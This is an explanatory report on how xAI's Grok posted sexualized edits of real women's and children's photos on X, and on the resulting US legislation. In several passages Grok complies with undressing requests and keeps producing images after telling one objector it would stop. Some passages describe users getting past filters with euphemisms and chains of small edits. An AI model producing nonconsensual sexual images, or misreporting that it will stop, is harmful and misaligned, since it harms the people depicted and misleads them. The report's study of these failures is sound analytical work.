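# The Grok sexualized-image controversy on X and the Senate's passage of the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026

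## Grok, X and the law on sexual deepfakes before December 2025

Grok is the chatbot and image generator of xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, and is part of X, the social network formerly called Twitter. xAI has owned X since March 2025. It became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in 2026 and has since changed its name. In late December 2025 and January 2026, X users had Grok turn photographs of real people, mostly women but also children, into sexualized images, which Grok posted publicly. The requests were short, and one of them, "Put her in a transparent bikini", still worked on 6 January, as Chan reported in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (2026).

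On 13 January 2026 the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act (Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act) by unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The bill would let people sue over "intimate digital forgeries", its term for realistic, computer-made intimate images of an identifiable person. Reporters immediately linked the vote to Grok. Bloomberg Law's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) called it a response to "a widening uproar", and Axios' *Grok deepfakes accelerate Hill action* (2026) said the backlash was "fueling a push on Capitol Hill". By early December 2026 the House of Representatives had not voted on the bill.

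Grok was already digitally undressing women in public replies on X eight months before the winter controversy. Congress had also passed two laws on intimate images before that winter, one creating a right to sue and the other creating a crime.

### How an image model edits a photograph

An image model is a neural network that has learned from a very large number of pictures and their accompanying text what a given thing tends to look like in pictures. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes one such model, Aurora, which xAI trained on billions of examples from the internet to predict the next "token" in a mixture of text and images. A token is a small unit, such as a fragment of a word or a patch of a picture, represented as a number. To draw a picture, this kind of model predicts the first patch from the user's instruction, then each later patch from the instruction and the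 patches before it.

Editing works the same way, except that the model also receives the user's photograph, so each new patch depends on both the photograph and the instruction. Where the user hasn't asked for a change, the most likely patch is close to the original, so the face, pose and background are preserved. Where the user asks for a bikini, the model generates skin and fabric like those in its training images. Other image models start from random noise and remove it in steps, with the text guiding each step. Flux, the first image model that Grok used, is one of these "diffusion" models, according to *Out of the Black Forest*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

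Both methods guess at the body under the clothes, so the result combines an invented body with a real, recognizable face, which later creates legal difficulties. A company also does not have to build a separate function for undressing people. xAI demonstrated Aurora's editing by turning a photograph of a cat into a cartoon, and the same operation can replace a dress with underwear. To allow edits like the cartoon but prevent undressing, a developer has to add a safeguard, meaning any measure that stops the product from making or spreading prohibited images. It might be a rule in the model's instructions, a filter that checks the request or the finished picture, or a human reviewer.

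Nudification tools are designed to alter a photograph of a clothed person so that the person appears undressed. DeepLearning.AI's *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* dates the first such app to around 2019. A typical tool finds the clothing in an uploaded photograph and uses an image model to fill that area with a nude body. The user receives the picture privately, from a website or chatbot, and has to post it elsewhere for other people to see it. Some of these tools found customers through advertisements on social media. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* mentions blocked searches for "nudify" and a lawsuit against one advertiser, and cites research by Indicator Media that found the problem still widespread afterwards.

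### Grok's image features, 2024 to 2025

xAI released Grok in November 2023 and promised that it would take on "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", a line that Newcombe quotes in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*. It could not make pictures until August 2024, when xAI added Flux, the work of a German startup called Black Forest Labs. NPR (2024) reported that only paying X users had access, and Fortune (2024) put the product's appeal down to a deliberate lack of substantial safeguards. There does seem to have been one firm rule. Grok reportedly refused nudity, though xAI had not published its exact policy, as GZERO Media noted in *What the Grok is going on?*. When Aurora surfaced briefly that December, ahead of its official release, TechRadar's *Grok accidentally releases a new AI image maker for a little while* again found nudity to be the only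 thing it apparently would not show.

Two changes to Grok in March 2025, neither related to sexual content, made the later abuse possible. Early in the month Grok began to answer publicly when a user tagged it in a post or reply, according to heise's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. On 22 March Musk posted a video of a new "Edit Image" option, described in Lokmat Times' *Grok New Feature* (2025), in which he uploaded a picture of himself and typed "add a black hat".

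By May 2025, Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, had noticed X users replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to "remove her clothes". Grok answered in the same thread with an image of the woman in a bikini or lingerie, or sometimes with a link to a separate chat that would produce one, according to *Grok AI allegedly misused to 'Remove Clothes' from women's photos on X* (Maiberg, 2025). It refused to generate fully nude images. In one case, it declined a request on grounds of privacy and consent after it had already generated an image of the same woman in her underwear.

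Maiberg had covered nudification tools for years and thought most of them were more exploitative than Grok in one respect, because they produce full nudes of anyone. But he considered Grok "particularly bad" because it was so easy to reach and because of where the altered images appeared. Users didn't have to find a disreputable website or upload anything, since Grok could use the photograph in the woman's own post. The altered version often appeared directly beneath that post, where she and her followers would see it.

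Newcombe wrote that the practice seems to have caught on first in Kenya, with dozens of users making such requests. When Phumzile Van Damme, a South African activist, asked Grok to explain the incident, it replied that the incident showed "a gap in our safeguards" and that a policy review was under way. A chatbot's explanation of its own failure is generated text and poor evidence of what its engineers knew or planned. X did not answer a request for comment from 404 Media, Maiberg's outlet. After the article appeared, Grok began to answer these requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. So by the middle of 2025 xAI had public notice of the problem, and Grok could evidently refuse at least the requests that used the wording reporters had publicized.

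Grok Imagine followed in August 2025. It made pictures from text and turned them into short videos using one of four presets, "custom", "normal", "fun" and "spicy", according to The Independent. For The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025), a reporter asked for a picture of the singer "celebrating Coachella with the boys" and chose "spicy". The result was a deepfake, a realistic synthetic or altered image or video of a real person. It showed Swift tearing off her clothes until she was topless, although the prompt had not mentioned nudity. The old rule against nudity no longer applied, at least for this product.

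Grok Imagine was at first available only to subscribers, but from 7 August anyone could use it for free, according to a letter to regulators from the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and allied groups. The groups also wrote that, in tests on 11 August, the app did not offer the "spicy" option for real photographs that users uploaded. EPIC (2025), a privacy organization that signed the letter, pointed out that the tool could still generate nudes resembling particular people, and that celebrities were at special risk because users could produce their likeness just by putting their name in a prompt.

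Grok began producing explicit material with the launch of Grok Imagine, to which Chan traces the January scandal, but people had already been using Grok's reply account on X to digitally undress strangers in public. The Consumer Federation of America also distinguished the app from the account in a later letter, saying that the summer's app had made it somewhat harder to use real photographs, whereas from late December the Grok account on X altered them on request in a public feed.

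### Sexualized images and intimate images

Most people who saw Grok's replies in May 2025 would have called them sexual, but most of the replies would not have counted as intimate images under federal law.

Most researchers who later counted Grok's output treated an image as sexualized if it presented a person sexually, including in a bikini or underwear. An intimate image is a narrower category. The U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, section 6851 of title 15, uses the term "intimate visual depiction" for an image showing an identifiable person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or the uncovered nipple of a female past puberty. The term also covers the display or transfer of sexual fluids, and a person engaging in sexually explicit conduct, a phrase Congress borrowed from the statute on child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

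A picture of a woman standing still in an opaque bikini meets none of these tests, even if she finds it humiliating and clearly never agreed to it. The topless video of Swift meets the first. Transparent fabric is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether a nipple that shows through cloth is "uncovered". Grok's rule in the spring of 2025 allowed underwear but not nudity, so it roughly matched the line in federal law. It is not known whether xAI intended this.

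### The 2022 right to sue

Some states, including California and Virginia, acted against sexual deepfakes in 2019 and 2020, but state laws still differ widely. When Congress renewed the Violence Against Women Act in March 2022, it created a federal right for people whose intimate images are disclosed without their consent to sue the discloser in federal court. The provision, section 6851, took effect on 1 October 2022. The plaintiff must show that the defendant knew there was no consent or recklessly disregarded whether there was. Agreeing to the making of an image, or sending it to one person, does not count as consent to its further distribution.

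A plaintiff who wins may recover legal costs and either actual losses or $150,000 in liquidated damages, a sum set by law that requires no proof of the amount lost. The court may order the defendant to stop showing the image and may let the plaintiff use a pseudonym. A guardian can sue on behalf of a child. Congress excluded most commercial pornography, good-faith disclosures to the police or in court, and matters of public concern.

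The statute was written with leaked private photographs in mind and does not mention synthetic ones. It defines the depicted individual as someone "whose body appears in whole or in part" in the image. If a model has attached an invented torso to a real face, a defendant can argue that the plaintiff's body, or at least the relevant part of it, does not appear. A plaintiff can answer that a face is part of a body and that the same definition lets a person be identified by face or likeness. The Congressional Research Service called the point unsettled in its 2025 briefing *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The DEFIANCE Act, as the Senate passed it, would address the doubt by amending the same section to add digital forgeries.

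The remedy has two further limits. It covers only disclosure, so a person who makes a fake and keeps it private does not violate section 6851. It also probably offers little against platforms, because Section 230 shields online services from liability for content that others supply. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022) concluded that courts would most likely apply both statutes, so that a victim could sue whoever created or developed an image but not a site that merely hosted it. That analysis assumed that users uploaded the images and did not consider a platform whose own software generates them.

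### The Take It Down Act

Congress passed a second law, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, on 28 April 2025, a little over a week before the first reports of Grok's undressing replies. President Trump signed it on 19 May. The act has two main parts, which took effect a year apart.

The criminal part took effect the day the law was signed. It bans using an online service to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. The ban covers any "digital forgery", an intimate image made or altered by computer that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For a forgery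 of a child, the maximum is three years, and prosecutors must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse someone sexually. Threatening to publish is also a crime. Images that already count as CSAM remain under separate, older child-exploitation laws.

These conditions are partly meant to protect the Act from constitutional challenge. A law that restricts speech by its content faces the strictest review under the First Amendment, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the highest courts of six states had upheld similar laws with similar conditions. A digital forgery must be an intimate image to be covered, so the bikini pictures fall outside this law as well. Making a forgery without publishing it is not an offence under the Act. The Act also gives the person in the picture no right to sue, although a court that convicts someone must order restitution.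 For that reason, Aikey (2026) argued in the *University of Cincinnati Law Review* that removal was not enough and that victims needed their own civil claim.

Platforms are not clearly exempt from the Take It Down Act's criminal provisions. Latham & Watkins' client note *President Trump Signs "Take It Down Act" Into Law* (2025) describes these provisions as aimed at users who post the images. But Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal charges, and the Act's defence for companies that only provide a connection does not cover systems those companies own or control. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the company published the image "knowingly", which is difficult when software posts thousands of images that no employee has seen.

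The Act also requires platforms that mainly host users' content to provide a way for people to report intimate images of themselves. A valid report needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a short statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, enforces the duty. There is some doubt about whether it covers deepfakes, because the removal provisions use only the term "intimate visual depiction" and never "digital forgery". This could mean that Congress left forgeries out, but the more natural reading seems to be that the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction and so includes it. The Congressional Research Service set out both readings without choosing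 between them.

X clearly fits the definition of a covered platform. But Congress had given platforms a year to prepare, and the Commission began enforcing the removal duty only on 19 May 2026, according to Mondaq. On the day of the Senate vote, Bloomberg Law wrote that the existing law "requires social media companies to remove such content within 48 hours". That described the statute correctly, but the requirement would not be enforceable for another four months. A woman who found a faked nude of herself on X in January 2026 could report it under X's own rules, but no federal deadline obliged the company to act.

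## How a request to Grok became a public image, and which safeguards failed

In late December 2025, if a woman posted a holiday photograph on X, another user could reply, tag Grok's account, and describe in a few words how her clothes should change. Grok's image model would edit the photograph, and Grok's account would post the result in the same thread. Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) explained that the text and images Grok generates when tagged appear as posts on X.

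The user could not see the picture before it became public. The woman received a notification for each reply under her post, as the legal publication Lawfare pointed out. The user also couldn't delete the picture, because it belonged to Grok's account, a problem that a programmer raised on X, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*.

### The "Edit Image" button

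Users had been able to tag Grok in a reply since March 2025, and in late December X added a button for editing images. The New York Times' *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026), an opinion article by the Stanford policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn, dates Musk's announcement of the button to Christmas Eve. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reproduces a post by Musk dated 25 December, along with a user's complaint from the day before. When users pointed the mouse at a photograph on the website, an "Edit Image" icon appeared, and clicking it opened a box for instructions. In Musk's demonstration, a user added two children to a photograph of a couple. The button appeared on everyone's pictures. People could not switch it off for their own posts, and X did not tell them when somebody used it.

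Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025) noted that the mobile app had offered the same kind of editing since at least April, but only in a menu that opened when a user pressed and held a picture, so few people would have found it by accident. The button on the website was hard to miss. According to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), X at first offered image generation and editing free, with daily limits. Free access lasted until 9 January, when xAI began to restrict the feature.

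Accounts differ on what happened to a picture made with the button. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that X posted the edits as replies. AlternativeTo's *X now lets any user AI-edit other users' images without consent* said that users saw a preview and could then choose to share the picture. If the second description is right, users of the button could reconsider before the picture was posted, unlike those who tagged Grok in a reply.

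It is uncertain how much of the wave of sexualized images the button caused. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, wrote that complaints poured in after its release. David Thiel, a former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, likewise blamed the merging of xAI's editing tools into X in December, speaking to the Washington Post for its February 2026 investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. But users didn't need the button to get altered pictures posted under women's own posts, because they could tag Grok in a reply. Chan described a change in Grok's behaviour, writing that it "apparently" began to grant a large number of requests to modify other people's pictures. The publicity around the button may have taught many more users that Grok could edit photographs, or xAI may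 have changed the model or its rules at around the same time, or both. The public evidence doesn't show which.

### What making and publishing in one step removed

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, lists four steps that were once needed to make and spread a sexualized picture of a real person: find a capable tool, obtain and upload a photograph of the person, generate the picture in private, and distribute it somewhere else. Each step took effort or some technical skill, but on X a user could complete all four with a single reply.

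The most important safeguard lost was probably the separation between generating an image and distributing it. Someone with a fake nude on a laptop still had to decide to publish it, find a site that would accept it, and post it from their own account. The site could check the image before it appeared. With Grok, a single request both generated the image and published it from an account the company owned. Other users could see the request and the result together and learn which requests worked. Lawfare wrote that requests rose sharply once it became clear that Grok would comply.

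The gap between making an image and uploading it had also given two businesses, the maker of the tool and the platform, a chance to stop it. On X, one company ran both, and any check on a tagged request had to happen in the short time before Grok replied.

### Training data, written policy and instructions

A developer's earliest chance to intervene is before training, by removing sexual pictures or pictures of children from the training data. A model that has seen few pictures of some kind is usually worse at making them. But Mithani (2025) reported in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, warns that a model able to draw a child and a nude adult can also combine the two. Removing only one of these concepts may not be enough, because filtering can be incomplete. Elissa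 Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that in preliminary results, her team automatically filtered out about 94 percent of the training material for a concept such as children, and the model could still draw a child wearing glasses.

Filtering the training data would have helped even less against Grok's edits, because the user's photograph already supplied the person and a developer of a general image model is unlikely to remove every picture of swimwear. It is also unclear what xAI filtered. A short disclosure in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company updated on 30 December, lists its training data as public internet data and material from users, contractors and other companies, and adds that xAI "cleans, processes or modifies datasets". It does not mention removing sexual pictures or pictures of children.

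Staff who label a model's outputs also influence what it learns. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that xAI at first told several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but had changed this practice by the summer of 2025. The company told one person who worked on the image generator that it was fine to label AI-made nudes. From the spring onwards, that person often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. This estimate is one worker's impression rather than a count, but it is consistent with what Maiberg found in public replies that May.

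xAI's written policy covered some of the abuse. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in effect from 2 January of that year, told users not to violate anyone's privacy, not to depict "likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", and not to sexualize or exploit children. The images of minors that Grok posted apparently broke the rule on children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). For adults the wording left more room for argument, since a picture of a woman in a bikini can be sexualized without being pornographic. The company later made the rule explicit. By August 2026 it had the name SpaceXSI, and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" as well as any other alteration that shows a real person in an intimate or sexual context.

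A policy like this lets the company suspend customers who break it, but the model can still generate forbidden pictures. Developers give rules to the model itself partly through a system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the conversation. xAI published Grok's safety instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Belanger examined them in January 2026 in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* and found that xAI had last updated them two months earlier. The instructions took priority over all others and forbade helping anyone who "clearly" intended to create CSAM. They also directed Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that the words "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage.

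There is a defensible reason for wording of this kind, because a chatbot that treats every mention of a teenager as suspicious will refuse many harmless questions. xAI had written in August that "malignant intent" was hard to tell from "mere curiosity". But the user's intent is a poor test for picture editing, because Grok usually had only a few words from which to infer it and users can hide a bad purpose. Alex Georges, the founder of AetherLab, which helps AI developers add safeguards, told Belanger that he could get harmful outputs from Grok just by "obfuscating my intent". He said even an honest user could get a bad result. If someone asked for a swimming school advertisement, a model whose training pictures link such scenes with young people in revealing clothes could produce an image of that kind.

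Georges has a commercial interest in this argument, and he acknowledged that he was making assumptions about how xAI checks Grok. It is also uncertain whether the published instructions governed picture editing on X. Still, they are the best available evidence of what xAI wanted Grok to refuse, and they set a high bar for refusal. The company's framework set a similar bar, with a "basic refusal policy" of declining requests that show clear intent to commit crimes posing "risks of severe harm to others". A request to put a stranger in a bikini would rarely meet that description.

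Objecting to Grok in conversation offered even less protection. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk and who went to court over the images, told PBS that Grok acknowledged her refusal, replied that it would stop, and then produced more pictures, some of them more explicit. A reply like that has no effect on the next request unless the system stores it as a rule.

### Checking the request and the photograph

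A separate filter can check a request before the model acts on it. The simplest filters look for forbidden words, and Grok may have had one, since in May 2025 it began to refuse the phrase that reporters had publicized. More capable filters are classifiers, models trained to sort text or pictures into categories such as allowed and forbidden. xAI's framework, which the company updated while the images were spreading, lists classifiers for both requests and outputs, but only for queries about "weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism". It gives no evidence of a filter for sexual content, but this does not prove there was none, because xAI wrote the framework partly to comply with a California law on catastrophic risks.

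Word filters fail here because the wording of an abusive request is often innocuous. A clothing shop might ask Grok to show the model in its own photograph in swimwear. The same request is abusive when the photograph shows a stranger, and potentially criminal when it shows a child, but a filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish these cases. Some users also attach a second image, of a costume for Grok to transfer, so the text contains almost nothing objectionable.

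A user may also get past a filter by asking for a series of small edits, each made to the previous result. If the filter compares each new picture only with the one before it, every step may pass even though the last picture is very different from the first. To catch this, the system would have to keep the original photograph and judge the whole change against it. Fontana and colleagues studied a sample of Grok conversations from February and March 2026, after X had added restrictions, and found that much of the abuse took this incremental form. They concluded that moderation focused on explicit words or on nudity would miss a good deal of it. An audit of 43 incidents by Lefkowitz, which the Delft researchers cite, had already shown that users also substitute euphemisms for forbidden words.

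In a statement that Siddiqui and colleagues quote, Musk blamed unexpected results on "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" and said that the company fixed such bugs immediately. Pfefferkorn made the point more carefully to PBS, saying that users are creative and that effective safeguards are difficult even for a platform that is trying in good faith. This reasonably explains the euphemisms and chains of edits, but not why short, plain requests to put women in transparent swimwear still worked in the first week of January. A filter that checked the photograph and the request together should have caught many of those.

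Such a filter needs to establish whether the photograph shows a real person and whether that person looks under 18. It could then block any edit that sexualizes a real person and apply stricter limits to pictures of children. It would misjudge the age of some older teenagers, and it could not easily tell whether a user was editing their own picture. People find these judgments hard too. Three of the Delft researchers independently labelled 200 conversations with substantial but far from complete agreement, and they sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person.

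Grok posted sexualized pictures of children, so either xAI had no effective age check on tagged requests or the check failed. In tests the previous summer, the Grok Imagine app had at least withheld its "spicy" setting from uploaded photographs. X could have used an even simpler rule that needed no image recognition. Because it had a record of which account posted each photograph, it could have let people edit only photographs they had posted themselves, or required the poster's permission. This would have prevented the typical case, in which a stranger replied to a woman's own post, though it would not have protected a woman whose photograph someone else had posted.

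X let anyone edit any image posted there. Roboin suggested that the terms of service might permit this, because users give X a licence to adapt what they post and to pass that licence on to others. But a copyright licence from the person who posted a photograph is not consent from the person in it, who is often someone else. Erika Hilton, a Brazilian lawmaker who reported Grok and X to federal prosecutors, made a similar objection in a post that Chan quotes, writing that the right to one's image "cannot be transferred" through a social network's terms of use.

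### Checking the picture and delaying publication

A check on the finished picture can catch harmful results whatever the request looked like. Georges recommended this to Belanger, using several independent models to assess the picture, because "you can't rely on the generator to self-police". An output filter that only detects nudity would let most bikini pictures through, for the same reason that federal law does. A better filter would compare the new picture with the original and assess whether the edit had sexualized a real person. Fontana and colleagues want platforms to run such checks before an edited picture goes public.

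In the spring of 2025, Grok refused requests for full nudity in public replies, which suggests there was some control over its output. Outsiders cannot tell whether that control was an instruction, an effect of training, or a filter.

According to Siddiqui and colleagues, X's automatic system for finding CSAM typically matched uploads against a database of known illegal images. These databases usually hold hashes, short codes calculated from each picture, so that a platform can find copies without storing the pictures. The method works reasonably well for catching old material that people recirculate, but hardly at all for pictures Grok had just made, because those would not be in any database.

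Delaying publication would have given other checks time to work. X could have sent doubtful pictures to human reviewers, or shown each picture privately to the user who requested it, which would have restored some of the separation between making a picture and publishing it. Reviewers couldn't look at every picture on a service of this size, so human review depends on a filter to pick out doubtful ones. Nothing in the public record suggests that tagged requests went through such a filter. Bloomberg Law reported that the images of minors were removed only after Grok had published them.

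In its framework, xAI presented Grok's public replies on X as a benefit because they let the company observe risks as they appear and respond quickly. It called this "an accelerant" for finding and reducing risks. That makes some sense for factual errors, which readers can spot and correct, but a sexualized picture of a real person has begun to cause harm by the time anyone at the company sees it.

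### User reports

User reports can catch what automatic systems miss, including pictures that are abusive only in context. But they come after publication, and someone has to see the picture and recognize it. xAI's policy gave users a "Report Issue" option inside Grok and an email address. X made a broader commitment in 2024, when it adopted the IBSA Principles, a voluntary code on image-based sexual abuse. According to Belanger, X agreed under the code to provide easy reporting tools and support victims quickly.

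Evidence from before the winter controversy suggests that X handled such reports poorly. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 audit in which Qiwei and colleagues reported images on X in two ways. X removed none of the images reported through the form for nonconsensual nudity within three weeks, but it quickly removed those reported for copyright infringement. X therefore had a working process for removing images quickly, at least for copyright owners.

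Complaints about Grok were easy to find in 2025. One X post in June about Grok undressing women in images drew more than 27 million views, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. When a user complained again around the turn of the year, Parsa Tajik, an xAI employee, replied that the team was "looking into further tightening" the guardrails, Insurance Journal reported. X's official response focused on users. Its Safety account promised to remove illegal content, permanently suspend those responsible and work with the police. Those measures may deter some people, but they do little about degrading images that are legal, and they do not change Grok.

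### Staff

All of these measures need people to build them, monitor how they perform and sometimes delay a release. xAI had very few people doing this work. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that its AI safety team consisted of "just two or three people for most of 2025", while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The figure for xAI came from two people who spoke to the Post, and xAI did not answer the newspaper's questions. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) compared the size of xAI's team with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of the year.

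The figure covers only the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as the use of Grok to build cyberweapons. Other people at the two companies also worked on safety. A small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving, a few weeks before the edit button appeared. X's own safety teams repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. They also had trouble working out which team at xAI to contact.

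X's staff identified the risk, but according to the Post, management ignored them, so a larger safety team might have made less difference than the contrast with OpenAI suggests. The Post's sources said the company wanted people to use Grok for longer. Musk promoted a metric called "user active seconds", which recorded how long people spent conversing with the chatbot, and xAI relaxed its limits on sexual material and released flirtatious AI companions. Some of these sources are anonymous and some are former employees who may have grievances, but the Post also obtained documents, including a waiver in which staff were asked to accept working with sexual content.

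Vergnolle goes further and argues that Grok's guardrails "were not missing by accident". The Post's reporting supports this for sexual content in general. It is less clear whether anyone at xAI decided to let users undress strangers in images or the company left a known problem alone. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one to build models that detect prohibited content in areas including child safety. This suggests that any detection it had before was inadequate.

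### Rival image products

Other companies' written rules were not much stricter than xAI's. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in effect from 29 October 2025, bar users from using its services for "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". The reference to consent improves on xAI's ban on pornographic likenesses, because undressing someone in a picture without their consent is wrong even when the result is not pornographic. But the policy's list does not define "intimate", and a bikini picture might or might not count. If wording were the main safeguard, ChatGPT and Grok would have carried fairly similar risks.

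Companies differed more in what they did to support their rules. Meta and Microsoft, which both offer image generators, committed in 2024 to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, Mithani reported. The principles include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM, in which testers pose as abusers and try to get past the model's safeguards. Siddiqui and colleagues wrote that the biggest AI companies had typically set strict limits on creating and editing pictures to prevent CSAM and fake images of celebrities. They also quoted David Evan Harris, a Berkeley professor who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, who thought companies across the industry were loosening limits on realistic images of real people as they competed for users.

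It is harder to establish how well the rivals' safeguards worked than what the companies promised. According to Mithani, companies seldom discuss their CSAM tests publicly, possibly because they fear legal consequences. Georges said his team had probed Grok and obtained "really bad content", but he was speaking hypothetically when he compared, for Belanger, a product that fails against 30 percent of attacks with one that fails against 1 percent. Belanger also noted that Grok was not the only chatbot to sexualize pictures of real people without their consent.

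Unlike Grok's replies on X, ChatGPT's responses usually appear in a private window, so a failure of its safeguards does not publish anything by itself. Meta's position was closer to xAI's because it owns both social networks and an image generator. Even so, Thiel told the Post that Grok was "completely unlike" any other service that alters images.

### Legal limits on testing for CSAM

The law may partly explain the weak safeguards. The obvious way to test whether a model will produce CSAM is to ask it to, but if it complies, the tester has created an illegal image. US federal law doesn't protect companies or researchers who do this, even if they are trying to fix the model. Arkansas and some other states exempt such testing from their own laws, but a state exemption is no defence to a federal charge. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while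 abusers face no such restraint.

The restrictions extend beyond testing. *Position* (2026), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, tabulates what different groups may lawfully do. AI developers can use hashes of known CSAM, but they cannot generate the material and, with narrow exceptions, cannot look at it or train a model on it. Of the groups in the table, only law enforcement can generate it. These restrictions make it difficult to build a good detector, since engineers normally improve a classifier by examining its errors. Thorn's engineers have to wait for authorized partners to examine them. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that legal barriers and the toll on researchers' welfare have left the whole subject understudied.

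Pfefferkorn's preferred remedy is a narrow federal safe harbour for companies that test their own models. The Justice Department could also publish a promise not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, though a later administration could withdraw it. The main risk is that abusers would pose as testers, so she would protect only a company's employees and contractors. She described the proposal as politically difficult because some people in Congress see any such protection as a favour to big technology companies.

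In Britain, too, developers could face criminal liability for material they created in safety tests (PublicTechnology, 2025). In November 2025, ministers announced legislation that would let them authorize AI developers and charities to do this testing, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

Pfefferkorn applied the argument to xAI in a New York Times article. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her as writing that such companies "can and should do more", including rigorous testing, but that fear of current law deters them. The law is a real obstacle to testing with images of children, but much less of one for images of adults, who made up most of the people in Grok's sexualized pictures. xAI could have asked adult employees to volunteer photographs of themselves and checked whether Grok would undress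 them. It could also have tested whether its filters blocked requests before Grok generated a picture. Even without tests, xAI could have learned that Grok complied with such requests, because Grok had been posting the results publicly since at least May.

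## How many sexualized images Grok made

Grok posted its images publicly, so outsiders could count them. This is rarely possible with nudification tools that deliver their results privately. xAI did not help with the counting. When the Associated Press asked for comment, the company sent the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies", according to Chan.

The published counts range from 102 requests in ten minutes to about 3 million images in 11 days. They differ partly because some researchers counted users' requests and others counted the images Grok produced, and because not all of them defined a sexualized image the same way.

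### Counts published before the Senate vote

The first count, in Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), covered only ten minutes. Reporters reviewed the public requests that Grok received around midday, US Eastern time, on 2 January, the day the article was published. They found 102 attempts to have Grok put people into bikinis. Most of the targets were young women, but there were a few men and one monkey. Grok complied fully at least 21 times and partly in seven more cases, for instance by stripping a woman only to her underwear. The reporters could not always tell what Grok had done with the other 74 requests, so these were not necessarily refusals. Most of the requests vanished from X within 90 minutes.

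The Guardian (2026) reported a far larger number on 11 January, from the research firm Peryton Intelligence, which counted 199,612 requests on 2 January. Extrapolating from the ten minutes that Reuters watched gives only about 14,700 requests for a full day. Ten minutes is too short a sample to estimate a full day reliably, and Peryton may have included requests unrelated to bikinis. Both figures are for requests rather than images, and Grok did not grant every request.

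In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) analysed 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. Bouchaud collected the images on 2 January without selecting for any kind of content. Google's AI model Gemini labelled whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether the person was in "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. About 53 percent of the images showed someone in minimal attire, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud confirmed the proportions by examining 100 images, which was enough to detect a large error by Gemini but not one of a few percentage points. The report gives no total for Grok's output, and Bouchaud did not claim that the findings held beyond the images collected.

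Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies social media and deepfakes, analysed what Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and classed about 6,700 images an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying". Bloomberg published the figure on 7 January, in an article that The Star reprinted in full as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The five other leading websites for such material averaged 79 new images an hour. The article does not make clear whether that was 79 each or 79 together, but in either case Grok produced at least about 17 times as many as all five combined. Oh also calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualized, far above the 53 percent that Bouchaud found. The article does not explain how Oh classified the images.

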